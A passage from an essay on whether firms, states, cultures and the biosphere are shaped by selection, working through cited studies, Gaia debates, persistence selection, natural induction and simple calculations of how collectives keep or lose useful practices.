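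In *Productivity, market selection, and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) made this kind of division for manufacturing in France, Germany, the UK and the US. They found that learning within firms mattered more than market selection, and that larger firms drove the learning. They also found that the link between a firm's productivity and its growth was weak in all four countries, though somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. Growth depended more on changes in a firm's relative efficiency than on its existing level.

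Italian and French data support the same conclusion. In theory, productive firms should earn higher profits, which should help them invest and expand because borrowing is difficult. Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, found that more efficient firms stayed more profitable, but that productivity and profitability had little or no relationship with growth. The owners of efficient firms seem to keep the extra money rather than use it to drive out their rivals.

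Gwern takes the efficiency gaps as evidence that good firms can't replicate, but the gaps would also persist if the market let bad firms survive, and it seems to. Dosi and Pereira describe a long tail of unproductive firms that keep surviving, with no sign that selection has become stricter over time. Both explanations may be right, and either would mean that selection among firms is weak.

The first sum mixes invention with imitation, because learning within a firm includes copying its competitors. The division also doesn't show why firms learn. Managers who fear bankruptcy may work harder to improve, so competition could matter a good deal even if hardly any firms went bankrupt. But selection would then be working through people's foresight, which is very different from how it works in beetles.

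For firms, then, selection plausibly explains why grossly unworkable arrangements are rare, and perhaps why many old companies began with plenty of capital. It doesn't explain accounting systems, assembly lines or research departments, which people designed, adjusted in use and copied from other firms.

### States that age

States last longer than firms, and there have been far fewer of them. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists just over 440 states from the past 5,000 years, though it is incomplete and leaves out city-states. *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) gives that figure as a typical lifespan, which leaves time for about 25 lifetimes in a row. The gene in Yudkowsky's example would need thirty times as many. Because so few states exist at once, luck would also outweigh most small advantages.

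*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) examined how a state's risk of ending changed with its age, using Kemp's data on 324 premodern states and a second database. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed, then levelled off. By comparison, a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

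The average risk of a state ending rose as a cohort of states aged. If selection were steadily weeding out fragile states, the risk should have fallen, as it does with the sound and shaky companies. Some states may still have been more durable than others, but for two centuries something that worsened with age outweighed the difference. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich an elite at everyone else's expense as possible causes. Selection doesn't seem to have removed these problems from later states.

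Kemp reports that an earlier study of 42 ancient empires, by Samuel Arbesman, instead found a constant risk, so that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at 200. The newer study has many more cases, but the larger problem is what counts as an end. Kemp's dates include total collapses, Rome's change from republic to empire, and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. After a coup, the same officials may go on collecting the same taxes, so counting coups as ends measures how long rulers last and gives much less evidence about which ways of organising a state survive.

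Conquest looks more like selection among states. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* reports a computer simulation of the Old World in which 30 per cent of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires all collapsed from within, because no rival was big enough to invade them. The simulation assumes that every agrarian state is prone to internal collapse, so it isn't evidence that real ones were. But it does suggest that selection by conquest would be weakest for the most successful conquerors.

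The historian Peter Turchin thinks warfare was the main engine behind the rise of large states. In 2020 he, Thomas Currie and colleagues compared regions of Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years and found that large societies had developed more often where farming was older and where the Eurasian steppe was nearer. They used distance from the steppe as a proxy for intense warfare because mounted raiders came from there. The proxy is imperfect because people near the steppe would also have had more chances to learn about horses and new weapons.

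Selection could therefore explain some of the traits that decide wars, such as a state's size and its ability to raise an army. It does not explain the details of courts, censuses and constitutions well. Rulers and officials designed those, often working from a neighbour's version, and a state can lose a war for reasons unrelated to its courts.

### Cultures without dead members

The best case for selection among human groups concerns their customs. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich set it out in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2002), where they define culture as information people get from others by imitation or teaching and keep in their heads or in books. People differ in what they learn and pass it on, so culture is a kind of inheritance. Group selection in Price's sense can then act on any heritable differences between groups.

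Their theory, cultural group selection, avoids an obstacle that weakens genetic group selection, where migration mixes the groups. Suppose that in each generation two villages each draw a tenth of their members from the other. A genetic difference between them shrinks by a fifth every generation, so only about a tenth of it is left after ten. But newcomers can change their habits, unlike their genes. If they conform to local custom, or if their neighbours punish them when they don't, the villages' customs can stay as different as they were.

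The members of a losing group don't have to die either. Turchin explains in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that a New Guinean clan typically ends when it loses a war and its people scatter to relatives in other clans. The clan and its customs disappear, but most of its members survive. Groups can also copy a more successful neighbour without any war or anyone being replaced.

In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) tested the violent version of the theory with records from New Guinea. Turchin reports that they found between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of a people's clans died out per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites the same study for a rate of 10 per cent.

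A simple calculation turns such rates into the time a custom needs to spread. Assume that only clans without the custom die out, at a rate e per generation, and that surviving clans of both kinds fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation. To go from 10 to 90 per cent of clans, the ratio has to grow 81-fold, which takes

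ln 81 / −ln(1 − e)

generations.

| Clans that die out per generation | Time for a custom to go from 10 to 90 per cent of clans |
|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest) | 6,800 years |
| 10% | 1,040 years |
| 16.7% (median) | 600 years |
| 31.3% (highest) | 290 years |

These times are underestimates, because no real custom protects a clan completely. If a custom only cut the risk from 17 to 12 per cent, the same spread would take about 1,900 years. So selection through the extinction of clans might explain customs that took many centuries to spread, but not ones that changed within a few generations.

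Turchin himself doubts that selection between groups did much in New Guinea. By one estimate, 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga died in war or from related causes. But the clans that fought mostly belonged to the same people and spoke the same language, so when one replaced another, little of the wider culture changed. New Guinea has more than a thousand languages, which suggests that whole peoples rarely wiped one another out. Turchin attributes this to mountains and forests, which kept wars local. On the Eurasian steppe, where armies faced no such barriers, a few peoples replaced many others over thousands of kilometres.

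Imitation can be much faster, because no group has to lose a war for a custom to spread. As an invented example, suppose each group looks at one other group a year, chosen at random, and has a one-in-twenty chance of adopting a custom it sees there. The custom would go from 10 to 90 per cent of groups in about 90 years. Doug Jones, one of Turchin's readers, suggested that states themselves mostly spread this way, with the first state in most regions forming in response to a neighbouring state.

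The more a theory relies on imitation, though, the less it is about groups. Carlos Santana and colleagues objected in 2016 that a less successful group usually adopts only some of a successful group's customs, and that group selection may not explain why it adopts those. Their example was the mixing of religions. A people might adopt a conqueror's god without the rules that had helped the conqueror win. If groups copy customs one at a time, each custom spreads according to how attractive it is to copy, which may have little to do with whether it helps a group.

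### Useful customs and useless ones

Whatever the process, some traditions are useful even though nobody knows why. In *History as evolution*, Nunn describes how cooks in many parts of Latin America boil maize with limestone or ash. This helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a disease common among people who live mainly on maize, but the cooks who kept up the practice didn't know that. A survey of 4,578 meat recipes from 36 countries found that people use more microbe-killing spices in hotter places, where meat presumably spoils faster. The Naskapi of eastern Canada chose where to hunt caribou by reading the cracks in a burnt shoulder blade. Nunn argues that this made their hunting random, so caribou couldn't learn to avoid them. The argument is ingenious, but it rests on game theory rather than a comparison of hunts.

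All of these examples can be explained without selection among groups. A family that prepares its maize well is healthier than neighbours who don't, so the practice could spread within a village as people copied the healthier families. Evidence for group selection would have to come from customs that are bad for the individual but help the group, such as risking one's life in its wars.

Nunn also sets out a model that shows how traditions can persist without making anybody better off. People choose between two actions, of which one gains them β and the other loses them β. They can pay a cost κ to find out which is right, or copy someone from the previous generation for nothing. In each generation, there is a chance Δ that the environment is drawn afresh, so that either action is equally likely to be right. The share of people who copy settles at

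x = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ)),

as long as κ is greater than Δβ. With β = 10, κ = 2 and Δ = 0.1, about 56 per cent of people copy. Everyone then gets 8 on average, exactly what they would get if nobody copied at all. Copying is cheap, but the more people do it, the more likely they are to copy someone who is out of date.

So the survival of a tradition is not evidence that it helps the society that keeps it. Nunn thinks the real advantage of culture is that people can improve on what they inherit, which the model leaves out. But the model's prediction that tradition is worth more when conditions are stable seems right. Nunn and Paola Giuliano found that people whose ancestors lived through fewer swings in climate put more weight on tradition today.

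Gwern is much more sceptical about culture as a whole. Large cultures often last for millennia, so there have been few deaths for selection to act on. Each culture contains thousands of practices, hardly any of which affect whether the culture survives. Practices also change quickly. Folk remedies, for example, differ over short distances, and in one place over a few centuries. Because there is so little selection and copying errors are so common, Gwern expects selection to preserve only a few practices that matter a great deal and are easy to pass on.

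Gwern makes an exception for farming, where farmers can see the results of a bad method at the next harvest and identify the cause fairly easily. Even so, modern breeding and methods raised yields enormously, so traditional farming had left a lot of room for improvement. In medicine, by contrast, patients often recover by themselves, so a healer can't easily tell whether a remedy helped. Gwern says hardly any traditional medicine works, apart from simple things like setting broken bones. Henrich and others accept that harmful practices spread too. They disagree with Gwern largely about how much of culture is useful, which nobody has a good way to measure.

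Selection among groups may explain some costly customs of loyalty and sharing, especially in places like the steppe, where whole peoples displaced one another. Useful methods of cooking and farming can develop without group selection, as long as individuals notice results and copy those who do well. Much of the rest of culture, including most remedies and probably most stories, is weakly selected at best. The obvious explanation for written law and formal schooling is that people designed them and learned from the results.

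## Can a collective be selected without reproducing?

Firms and states rarely have offspring but do have rivals, whereas the biosphere, meaning all life on Earth, has neither. In the 1970s James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed that life and its surroundings form a single system, which they called Gaia, that keeps the planet fit for life. The Earth has stayed habitable for billions of years while the sun grew steadily brighter. If Lovelock and Margulis were right that Gaia is the reason, it is a collective that regulates itself without ever having had a competitor.

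Many evolutionary biologists thought a collective could not be selected without reproducing. Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, describe Richard Dawkins's 1982 objection. Animals regulate their bodies well because ancestors that did so left more descendants than those that didn't. For planets to have evolved in the same way, the universe would have to be full of dead planets whose regulation had failed, and the successful ones would have to seed others with copies of their life. Gaia is a population of one and has no offspring, so it fails Lewontin's conditions. Dawkins also doubted that selection among the organisms on a single planet could produce such regulation, because organisms that spent resources to benefit everyone would lose out to those that didn't. The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle had argued in 1981 that harm to the planet might take millions of years to affect the organisms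 that caused it, and that by then they would have replaced their less harmful competitors.

Meynell and Lopez reply that Gaia could be an organism without being something that evolves by natural selection. On their view, something is an organism if its parts work together to maintain it. They compare Gaia to a person together with the microbes in their gut. People pick up these microbes from many places, so the person and microbes aren't inherited as a unit, but they do digest food as a unit. Working together in this way may be a good reason to call the Earth an organism, but it doesn't explain how the planet came to regulate itself. To explain that, they draw partly on Doolittle, who has since become one of Gaia's defenders.

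### Survivors without offspring

Doolittle answers the objection with selection by survival. Traits that help things last become more common among those that remain, even if none of them reproduce.

Suppose there are 1,000 collectives. Half are durable, with a 1 per cent risk of failing each year, and half are fragile, with a 2 per cent risk. After 100 years, about 500 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 183 durable collectives and 500 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 66 fragile ones will be left.

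| Years | Collectives left | Share that are durable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 249 | 73% |
| 200 | 76 | 88% |
| 300 | 26 | 95% |
| 500 | 3 | 99% |

Durability becomes common even though no collective has changed or had offspring. But the survivors are no more durable than the best collectives were at the start. Nothing replaces the ones that failed, so hardly any collectives are left by the time nearly all of them are durable.

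Selection by survival can do more if the survivors change. Suppose all 1,000 collectives start out fragile, and each year every fragile one has a 1 per cent chance of gaining a trait that permanently halves its risk. After 100 years about 206 will be left, and 76 per cent of them will have the trait. Even if the trait made no difference to survival, 63 per cent would have it by then, so selection by survival accounts for the other 13 percentage points.

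A collective with the trait can also expect to last twice as long from then on, so it has more time to gain another. In *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, Lenton, Daines and colleagues think a biosphere could accumulate stabilising mechanisms in this way. But the calculation assumes that collectives never lose the trait, and it doesn't explain where the trait comes from. In a biosphere, it would presumably come from ordinary natural selection among organisms, and would stabilise the planet only by coincidence.

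### One system that keeps failing

Sequential selection can work on a single collective that fails repeatedly without being destroyed. Lenton and colleagues trace the idea to W. Ross Ashby, who in the late 1940s built a machine called the homeostat out of four wartime bomb-navigation devices. The machine had to keep four variables within set limits. Whenever they strayed outside those limits, it kept rewiring itself at random until it reached an arrangement that held them steady.

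On Earth, the process would begin when organisms evolve a trait that alters their environment. If the change eventually limits their own growth, the climate may stabilize. If it doesn't, conditions may approach the limits of what life can survive. In a "snowball Earth", for instance, ice covers almost everything and life survives in a few places such as hot springs. Life then spreads again from these refuges, and another round begins. A stable arrangement, once reached, lasts until a new evolutionary innovation or an outside shock upsets it.

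Suppose one arrangement in ten is stable and lasts 1,000 years, while each of the others lasts ten. In a typical run of ten arrangements, the system spends 1,000 years out of 1,090 in the stable one. Somebody who looked at a random moment would have a 92 per cent chance of finding it stable, though stable arrangements are no more likely to arise than before. The danger is that a collapse may be final. If each one has a 5 per cent chance of killing everything, the chance of ever reaching a stable arrangement is

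0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 69 per cent.

Simulations behave in roughly this way. In Greenhouse World, which Lenton and colleagues describe, organisms affect the temperature of the whole planet. Randomly assembled communities lose species until a simpler, stable community remains. A newly introduced species can upset that community and restart the process. Stability typically returns 10 to 30 times before all life dies out. Lenton and colleagues conclude that sequential selection finds arrangements that are good enough but can't refine them over time, as natural selection can.

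A more basic problem, which Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025) point out in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants for their distinct effects*, is that sequential selection assumes that no collapse makes the planet permanently uninhabitable. This is close to what the Gaia hypothesis was supposed to explain.

### Cumulative selection with a population of one

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) argues that even a single system can undergo cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state is about as durable as the ones just before it. Arthur calls the third condition memory. Without it, each round starts from scratch, and the system can't build on what it achieved before. In a population of organisms, reproduction provides the memory, and Arthur's conditions amount to Lewontin's.

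These conditions favour durable states because a change that makes the system more durable tends to stay, while one that makes it less durable soon gives way to another change. Arthur illustrates how much this can achieve without reproduction, using a single combination lock adapted from an example of Dawkins's. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and only one combination is right. Someone who spun all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find it. If each wheel stops for good once it shows the right letter, the search takes about a minute and a half. Even if the letters have to come right one at a time, from left to right, it takes only about ten minutes.

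The speed of the search depends on correct letters staying in place. Suppose each correct wheel also has a 1 per cent chance of being spun again every second. In the long run, each wheel will be right 80 per cent of the time. On average, about 18 of the 23 wheels will then be right, but all 23 will be right at once only 0.6 per cent of the time. Arthur calculates that if correct wheels are spun again above a certain rate, the search becomes no better than random guessing.

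A real collective may also have no way of keeping its good features while changing its bad ones. A crisis that removes a harmful arrangement may also destroy useful ones, or end the collective. Arthur acknowledges the second danger and suggests that one could add a further condition, that variations don't kill the system.

Pando, a clonal grove of quaking aspen in Utah, is Arthur's most concrete example. It covers about 40 hectares and may be thousands or tens of thousands of years old. Trunks last longer where the soil is good or fewer animals graze. New trunks come up within 30 or 40 metres of an old one, so a good patch can fill with trees over time. If they could come up anywhere, they would land on good patches only by luck. The grove's shape and density can therefore come to suit the ground without Pando competing against any other grove.

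Arthur grants that this could also count as ordinary natural selection among the trunks, and that Pando alone is no reason to change evolutionary theory. The process also explains fairly little. It accounts for where the trunks stand, but the aspen's leaves and its ability to send up new trunks from its roots presumably evolved among trees that reproduced and competed in the usual way.

Arthur makes a similar argument about the biosphere. If some species survive each collapse in refuges or as buried seeds, later rounds can build on earlier ones, so sequential selection becomes cumulative. Lenton and colleagues say it is unclear how much has carried over from one round to the next in the Earth's history.

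### Competition inside the whole

Another reply to Dawkins is to look for selection among the parts of the biosphere. Bourrat (2023), in *A Pricean Formalization of Gaia*, applies the Price equation to the planet. The selection term is zero because a population of one has no variation, and on this point Bourrat agrees with Dawkins. But the change within the planet can be divided further, among its parts.

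Bourrat's example is albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects. A planet has four ecosystems of equal size. One is white and reflects all the light, and three are black and reflect none, so the planet's albedo is 0.25. The white ecosystem then doubles in size and takes over the area of a black one, which raises the albedo to 0.5. The growth factors are 2 for the white ecosystem, 0 for the black one it replaced and 1 for each of the others. Their average is 1, so the covariance of growth with albedo is

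2/4 − 1 × 0.25 = 0.25,

which is the whole of the change. An observer who looked only at the planet would see one thing changing colour, while an observer who looked at the ecosystems would see selection. Bourrat holds that both descriptions are correct.

This makes Gaia compatible with natural selection, but it doesn't show that the change was good for the planet. A tumour also changes a body through selection among the body's parts. Bourrat therefore uses a separate argument from ecology to answer the worry about cheats. When organisms ruin only the patch they live on, less destructive neighbours move in. This check fails when the damage spreads through the whole atmosphere or appears only after a long delay. For those cases Bourrat relies on sequential selection, which carries the risk that a collapse will be final.

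Doolittle has also suggested that selection could act on the planet's nutrient cycles, in which microbes and other organisms turn elements such as nitrogen from one chemical form into another and back. He calls this view "it's the song, not the singer", because a cycle can continue while different species take over its steps. According to Arthur, the modern nitrogen cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years, though the species carrying it out have changed greatly. Two versions of a cycle might compete without either having offspring.

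Boyle and colleagues simulated such a contest. In their model, four species convert a nutrient between three forms. Two routes can recycle the nutrient, and one species is part of both. The by-products of the first route react with a reserve of a substance that affects the climate. Once the reaction has used up the reserve, the climate changes abruptly and suppresses a species that only the second route needs.

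The team ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. When the by-products and their effect on the climate were strong, the first route generally displaced the second. The outcome depended on the climate. In one pair of simulations, the first route took over when the climate part of the model ran ten times slower than the biology, but not when it ran twenty times slower. Selection within the species can't explain the outcome, because it favoured recycling equally strongly in all four. When the second route disappeared, the average level of the nutrient fell, so the first route was not better for life in general.

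Boyle and colleagues think that something like this happened around 2.3 billion years ago, when oxygen from photosynthesis built up in the atmosphere. The oxygen made most of the planet uninhabitable for organisms that could live only without it. Using a second model, they put the chance of the whole sequence of events at roughly one in twenty, which they call a best guess. They expect this kind of selection only in rare, major upheavals and don't claim that it gradually builds complex adaptations.

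The main model shows that such a contest is possible, but it provides little evidence about how often one occurs, because the researchers decided in advance which route's by-products would harm the other. The contest was also between two cycles, and selection between them could change what happens on a planet, but the planet itself would still have no competitors.

### Luck, observers and the word "selection"

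A lone survivor may have been lucky. In the example with two kinds of collective, 27 per cent of those left after 100 years are fragile ones that happened not to fail. Half of the collectives in that example were durable at the start. If only one in a hundred had been, about 97 per cent of the survivors would be fragile. Durable collectives would make up half of the survivors only after about 450 years, and by then all of the original 1,000 would probably be gone. So when durability is rare, even long survival is weak evidence that a collective is durable.

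Arthur replies that luck can't explain anything very complex. If a billion people each made a billion random guesses, they could expect to find a combination of only about 12 letters, far short of the lock's 23. The Milky Way has around 10¹² stars, so even if every star had a planet, chance alone would not produce an intricate system of regulation. This is a good argument if the Earth's regulation is intricate, but that regulation may be simple. In Daisyworld, a model that Andrew Watson and Lovelock published in 1983, black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, and white daisies cool it by reflecting sunlight. The black ones do better in the cold and the white ones in the heat, so together they keep the temperature steady. This takes only two kinds of daisy, and a planet might well get something that simple by luck.

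Nobody could have lived to study a biosphere that failed early on, so we can't infer from the Earth's survival how often biospheres survive. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), who defend the Gaia hypothesis, concede in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?* that the simplest form of selection by survival is little more than this observation. But they argue that selection by survival does have explanatory power when the survivors also change over time.

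The filter still has an effect even though only survivors have observers. An observer in a random survivor from the first example would still have a 73 per cent chance of being in a durable one. But she couldn't count the failures, so she couldn't tell how much filtering had taken place. Other planets might eventually provide this evidence. Lenton and colleagues suggest that if life tends to stabilise its planet, inhabited planets should be older on average than if life had no such effect.

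Some critics think this stretches the word "selection" too far. Arthur and Wilkinson make a similar complaint about Doolittle's attempt to bring Gaia within Darwin's theory, and report that Hermida and Okasha have made it too. In their view, it matters whether differences in persistence explain anything, not whether biologists call the process Darwinian. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, are also sympathetic to explanations based on persistence, but say that persistence without growth or reproduction limits how far improvements can build up. They restrict their framework to cases where several configurations exist side by side, which excludes the biosphere as a whole.

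The disagreement about the word "selection" matters less than whether a particular collective went through a filter, accumulated changes or competed with others. Suppose a government has ruled the whole world for a thousand years, an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. It can't have had any feature certain to destroy it within that time. If it nearly collapsed several times and reorganised itself after each crisis, its present arrangements are probably more stable than most earlier ones. But no better-run rival could have replaced it, so its courts might be slow and its schools poor. These faults could last as long as the government unless people inside it noticed and corrected them.

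## Could a weakly selected collective stay stable and capable?

A world government without rivals could keep its faults for centuries, but it could also forget how to do things it had once done well. Suppose it relies on many separate practices, such as ways of training judges or maintaining dams. Each practice has a 1 per cent chance per generation of becoming so garbled that it stops working. If nobody restores any of them, the share that still work after 100 generations is

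0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

Selection among governments could counter this loss by replacing the most forgetful ones, but repair can counter it too. Suppose three provinces each keep a copy of every practice, and once a generation officials compare the copies and correct any that differs from the other two. The government then loses a practice only if at least two copies fail in the same generation. The chance of that is

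3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

so about 97 per cent of the practices survive 100 generations.

| Arrangement | Practices left after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| One copy | 37% |
| Three copies, compared every generation | 97% |
| The same, but one failure in ten hits all three copies at once | 88% |
| Three copies, compared every ten generations | 77% |
| Three copies, compared every generation until officials forget to do so (a 1% chance per generation), then one copy | 72% on average |

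The last row accounts for people forgetting the practice of repair itself. The government could protect that practice by keeping three copies of the instructions for comparing copies. Cells have the same problem because DNA repair genes can mutate too, as *mutS* did in the bacteria that evolved a genetic switch.

Gwern points out that evolution designed the human body but plays no part in running it, yet the body's trillions of cells cooperate for up to a century with only rare defections. The body lasts this long by repairing itself, so a collective can persist for a long time without selection acting on it as a whole. But bodies wear out, and their repair systems evolved through competition among earlier bodies.

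Repair also can't adapt a design to a changed world. If every copy were perfect but one practice in a hundred went out of date each generation, only 37 per cent of the practices would still be useful after 100 generations, the same as with no repair. Repair by majority can also prevent improvement. If one province found a better way to maintain its dams, its copy would differ from the other two, and the officials would change it back.

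### Members who learn

To stay capable, a collective needs a way to tell improvements from errors. Its members can often do this by predicting what a change would do, or by trying it and looking at the results.

How fast a collective learns depends on how well it can connect results with decisions. Gwern imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. After years of trading and perhaps billions of decisions, its managers receive a single bit of information, and they can't tell from it whether the trouble was the accountant, the research budget or a war. If many such firms competed and the survivors could copy themselves reliably, good decisions would become more common. But this process is slow and expensive, and firms seldom produce new firms that resemble them.

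Members who can trace each result to its cause need far fewer trials. In Gwern's machine-learning example, a program has to balance a pole on a moving cart. A program that builds a model of the cart and plans with it can succeed within ten attempts, while standard methods that just reinforce whatever came before a success may struggle to do so within 10,000. But this kind of planning takes too much computation to be practical on much harder problems.

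Selection can also act on ideas inside the collective. Gwern quotes Karl Popper's remark that scientists try to let their false theories die in their stead, whereas a believer perishes with his false beliefs. A laboratory that gives up a theory, or a firm that withdraws a product, has selected against it and survived. This may be the main reason collectives that hardly compete can still improve. The process still involves selection, though, and natural selection produced the brains of the people who judge the ideas.

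### Springs that find better arrangements

Some researchers think a system can improve even if selection plays no part in how it works or how it came about. The Sudoku-solving ecosystem described earlier still needed natural selection to change how species affected one another. *Natural Induction* (Buckley, Lewens and colleagues, 2024) replaces the species with weights joined by springs, none of which reproduce, die or compete.

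Each spring has a natural length l and pulls or pushes when the distance r between its two weights is different. The network's total energy is

V = Σ ½k(r − l)²,

where k is the stiffness of the springs. When someone scatters the weights, they move until the forces balance. They usually can't satisfy every spring at once, so some springs stay stretched or squashed. The network has many such resting arrangements, some with much less strain than others, and it settles into whichever is closest to where it started.

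Real springs also deform a little. A spring with a natural length of 10 that is held at 14 for a long time might end up with a natural length of 11. In the simulation, each spring's natural length moves towards its current length at a rate proportional to the difference between them, but much more slowly than the weights move. The springs therefore resist the present arrangement less, and the network returns to it from more starting points. Buckley and colleagues left a network of 15 weights in one arrangement while its springs deformed. Afterwards it returned to that arrangement from more than 98 per cent of random starts.

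This is a memory of only one arrangement, and not necessarily a good one. The network starts to improve when repeated shocks scatter the weights and the springs take on traces of many arrangements. Arrangements with little strain can usually be reached from more starting points, so the network settles into them more often and they leave more traces. Features that these arrangements share, such as two particular weights resting close together, can then lead the network to new arrangements, as in the disturbed communities described earlier.

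The researchers tested this with 300 weights. Softened springs would make almost any arrangement look less strained, so they put each new arrangement back into a copy of the original network, let it settle and measured the energy there. In eight of ten runs, the final energy was more than three standard deviations below the original network's average, and the median was 3.4 standard deviations below. They also had networks solve an outside problem, represented by rigid springs alongside weaker ones that could deform. The results were similar, and on a harder problem with yes-or-no variables, eight of ten runs beat the average by more than four standard deviations.

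These gains are real but moderate. If the energies follow a bell curve, as their logarithms roughly do, about one random start in 3,000 would match the median result, so someone who tried a few thousand starts and kept the best would do about as well. The springs reach that result without anything to compare outcomes or store the best one.

Natural induction is less like selection than learning by members is. Even Arthur's broad definition of cumulative selection relies on some states lasting longer than others. In the spring network, each shock ends good and bad arrangements alike, and the good ones become more common because the network settles into them more often. *Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) presents natural induction as a mechanism of evolutionary adaptation different from natural selection.

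It is less clear how much natural induction helps real collectives. Buckley and colleagues name ecosystems, social networks and the biosphere as candidates, because shocks disturb them and their connections yield under stress, but they don't claim the right conditions are common. Shocks must be frequent enough to move the system through a range of arrangements, but rare enough to let it settle. Natural induction also suits problems made up of constraints between pairs, and it is easy to construct other problems it can't solve.

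The improvement is also not always the one people want. Suppose the staff of an office adjust their habits a little to whatever routine they have fallen into, and departures and emergencies keep upsetting that routine. They might end up with less friction than ever before but still do bad work. The work would improve only if doing it badly also strained relations among the staff, just as the rigid springs created strain in the second experiment.

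### Sharing improvements without competing

Gabora and Steel (2021), in *An evolutionary process without variation and selection*, describe another way for a group to improve, called self-other reorganisation, which they think might explain both culture and the earliest life. Each member is a self-sustaining network of reactions. The network can make everything it needs from the available materials, and something in those materials or the network triggers each reaction. In a mind, ideas take the place of chemicals, and one idea may prompt someone to combine two others.

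Suppose all members start out identical. One of them comes across something new and responds by making a useful product, such as a better fish hook. The others adopt it, one of them improves it, and the improvement spreads too. If products spread much faster than new ones appear, the members hardly ever differ. The group gets better at fishing without any member being born, dying or losing out to another.

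Gabora and Steel also calculate how much sharing helps. At each step in their model, somebody either starts a new line of products or improves the latest version in an existing line, and all these options are equally likely. If there are already C lines, the chance that the next step starts a new one is 1/(C + 1), so after n steps there are about √(2n) lines. Ten thousand people who take one step each and share everything will produce about 140 lines, with an average of about 70 versions each. If they share nothing and take an average of one step each, even the busiest person is unlikely to take more than about seven steps, so any line is unlikely to have more than about seven versions.

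The model's weak point is its assumption that new products are useful. Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024), in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*, object that the group improves only because the model leaves out harmful changes, which would spread just as easily. They compare the process to an epidemic from which nobody recovers. When they added decay and imperfect copying to a simulation of the process, the improvements no longer accumulated.

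In *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization* (2024), Gabora and Steel reply that the simulation contained no self-sustaining networks, so it didn't test their theory. They say that harmful elements can enter a network but are less likely than useful ones to become a stable part of it. In one of their examples, a man's wife calls him a moron, and he begins to take other events as proof that he is stupid. His therapist praises his problem-solving and laughs at his joke, and the belief that he is funny gradually weakens the belief that he is stupid. The therapist doesn't have to wait for him to produce many beliefs and then choose among them.

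That example shows that directed change can happen without selection, but the therapist provides the direction and has some idea of what will help. Before the therapy, the patient's belief that he was stupid was quite stable, because he kept finding support for it. A false rumour can persist in the same way, so stability alone doesn't seem to separate good ideas from bad ones. Gabora and Steel's other example, the training of language models, also has a source of direction, since training adjusts the model to reduce its errors.

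Whether the collective improves can depend on how well its members judge new ideas. Suppose one new idea in ten makes the collective better by one unit and the other nine each make it worse by one unit. If all of them spread, the collective loses 0.8 units per idea on average. If members adopt 80 per cent of the good ideas and reject 95 per cent of the bad ones, it gains 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035 units per idea. If they reject only 90 per cent of the bad ones, it loses 0.01. In this example, slightly worse judgement turns slow improvement into slow decline, although people share ideas as freely as before. Rejecting bad ideas is again selection inside the collective, so this version of the process still depends on selection, though not on competition among people.

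### Fast learning and slow correction

Members can also judge ideas carefully but by the wrong standard. Gwern describes many systems as having two loops. The inner loop learns quickly from frequent signals that stand in for what really counts, such as a website's number of daily users. The outer loop is slow and wasteful, but it depends on actual results such as profit, reproduction or survival. If the inner loop optimizes for something useless, the outer loop eventually replaces it.

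The AI laboratory DeepMind built both loops into programs that played a team game of capture the flag. Each program learned from the points it scored during matches, which came often. Learning from wins alone would have been very slow. But a program that learned only from points could have become good at scoring while its team kept losing, so DeepMind also selected among 30 programs based on which ones won. This selection adjusted how much each kind of point counted as a reward.

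On this account, a weakly selected collective should keep getting better at the wrong thing. A school system that rewards exam results may learn to produce excellent results even though students soon forget the material, and no rival system will replace it. A collective that learns faster can stray further before anything corrects it.

Gwern's discussion of pain suggests that the correction needn't be death or bankruptcy. In his view, pain acts as an outer loop within a single life. It ties people's plans to the state of their bodies and is hard to ignore. People who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. The surgeon Paul Brand gave such patients gloves and socks that warned them when pressure or heat became dangerous, but they ignored the warnings. When the devices gave electric shocks instead, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing and switched them on again.

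A collective could have something like pain if its auditors, courts or voters could force it to respond to bad results. But evolution made pain impossible to switch off at will, whereas people can abolish audits that other people designed. As with Brand's patients, those who find a warning most inconvenient may also control it. Gwern's account is therefore a good argument that collectives need checks on their proxies, but a less convincing one that only selection among collectives can provide them.

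### Is human culture going off the road?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks weak selection is already harming human culture. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares a culture to a car. A driver can stay on the road if the car isn't going too fast for the bends and the steering responds quickly enough. Similarly, a culture stays adaptive, meaning that the people who have it survive and multiply, if variety and selection keep up with changes in its surroundings and its own habits.

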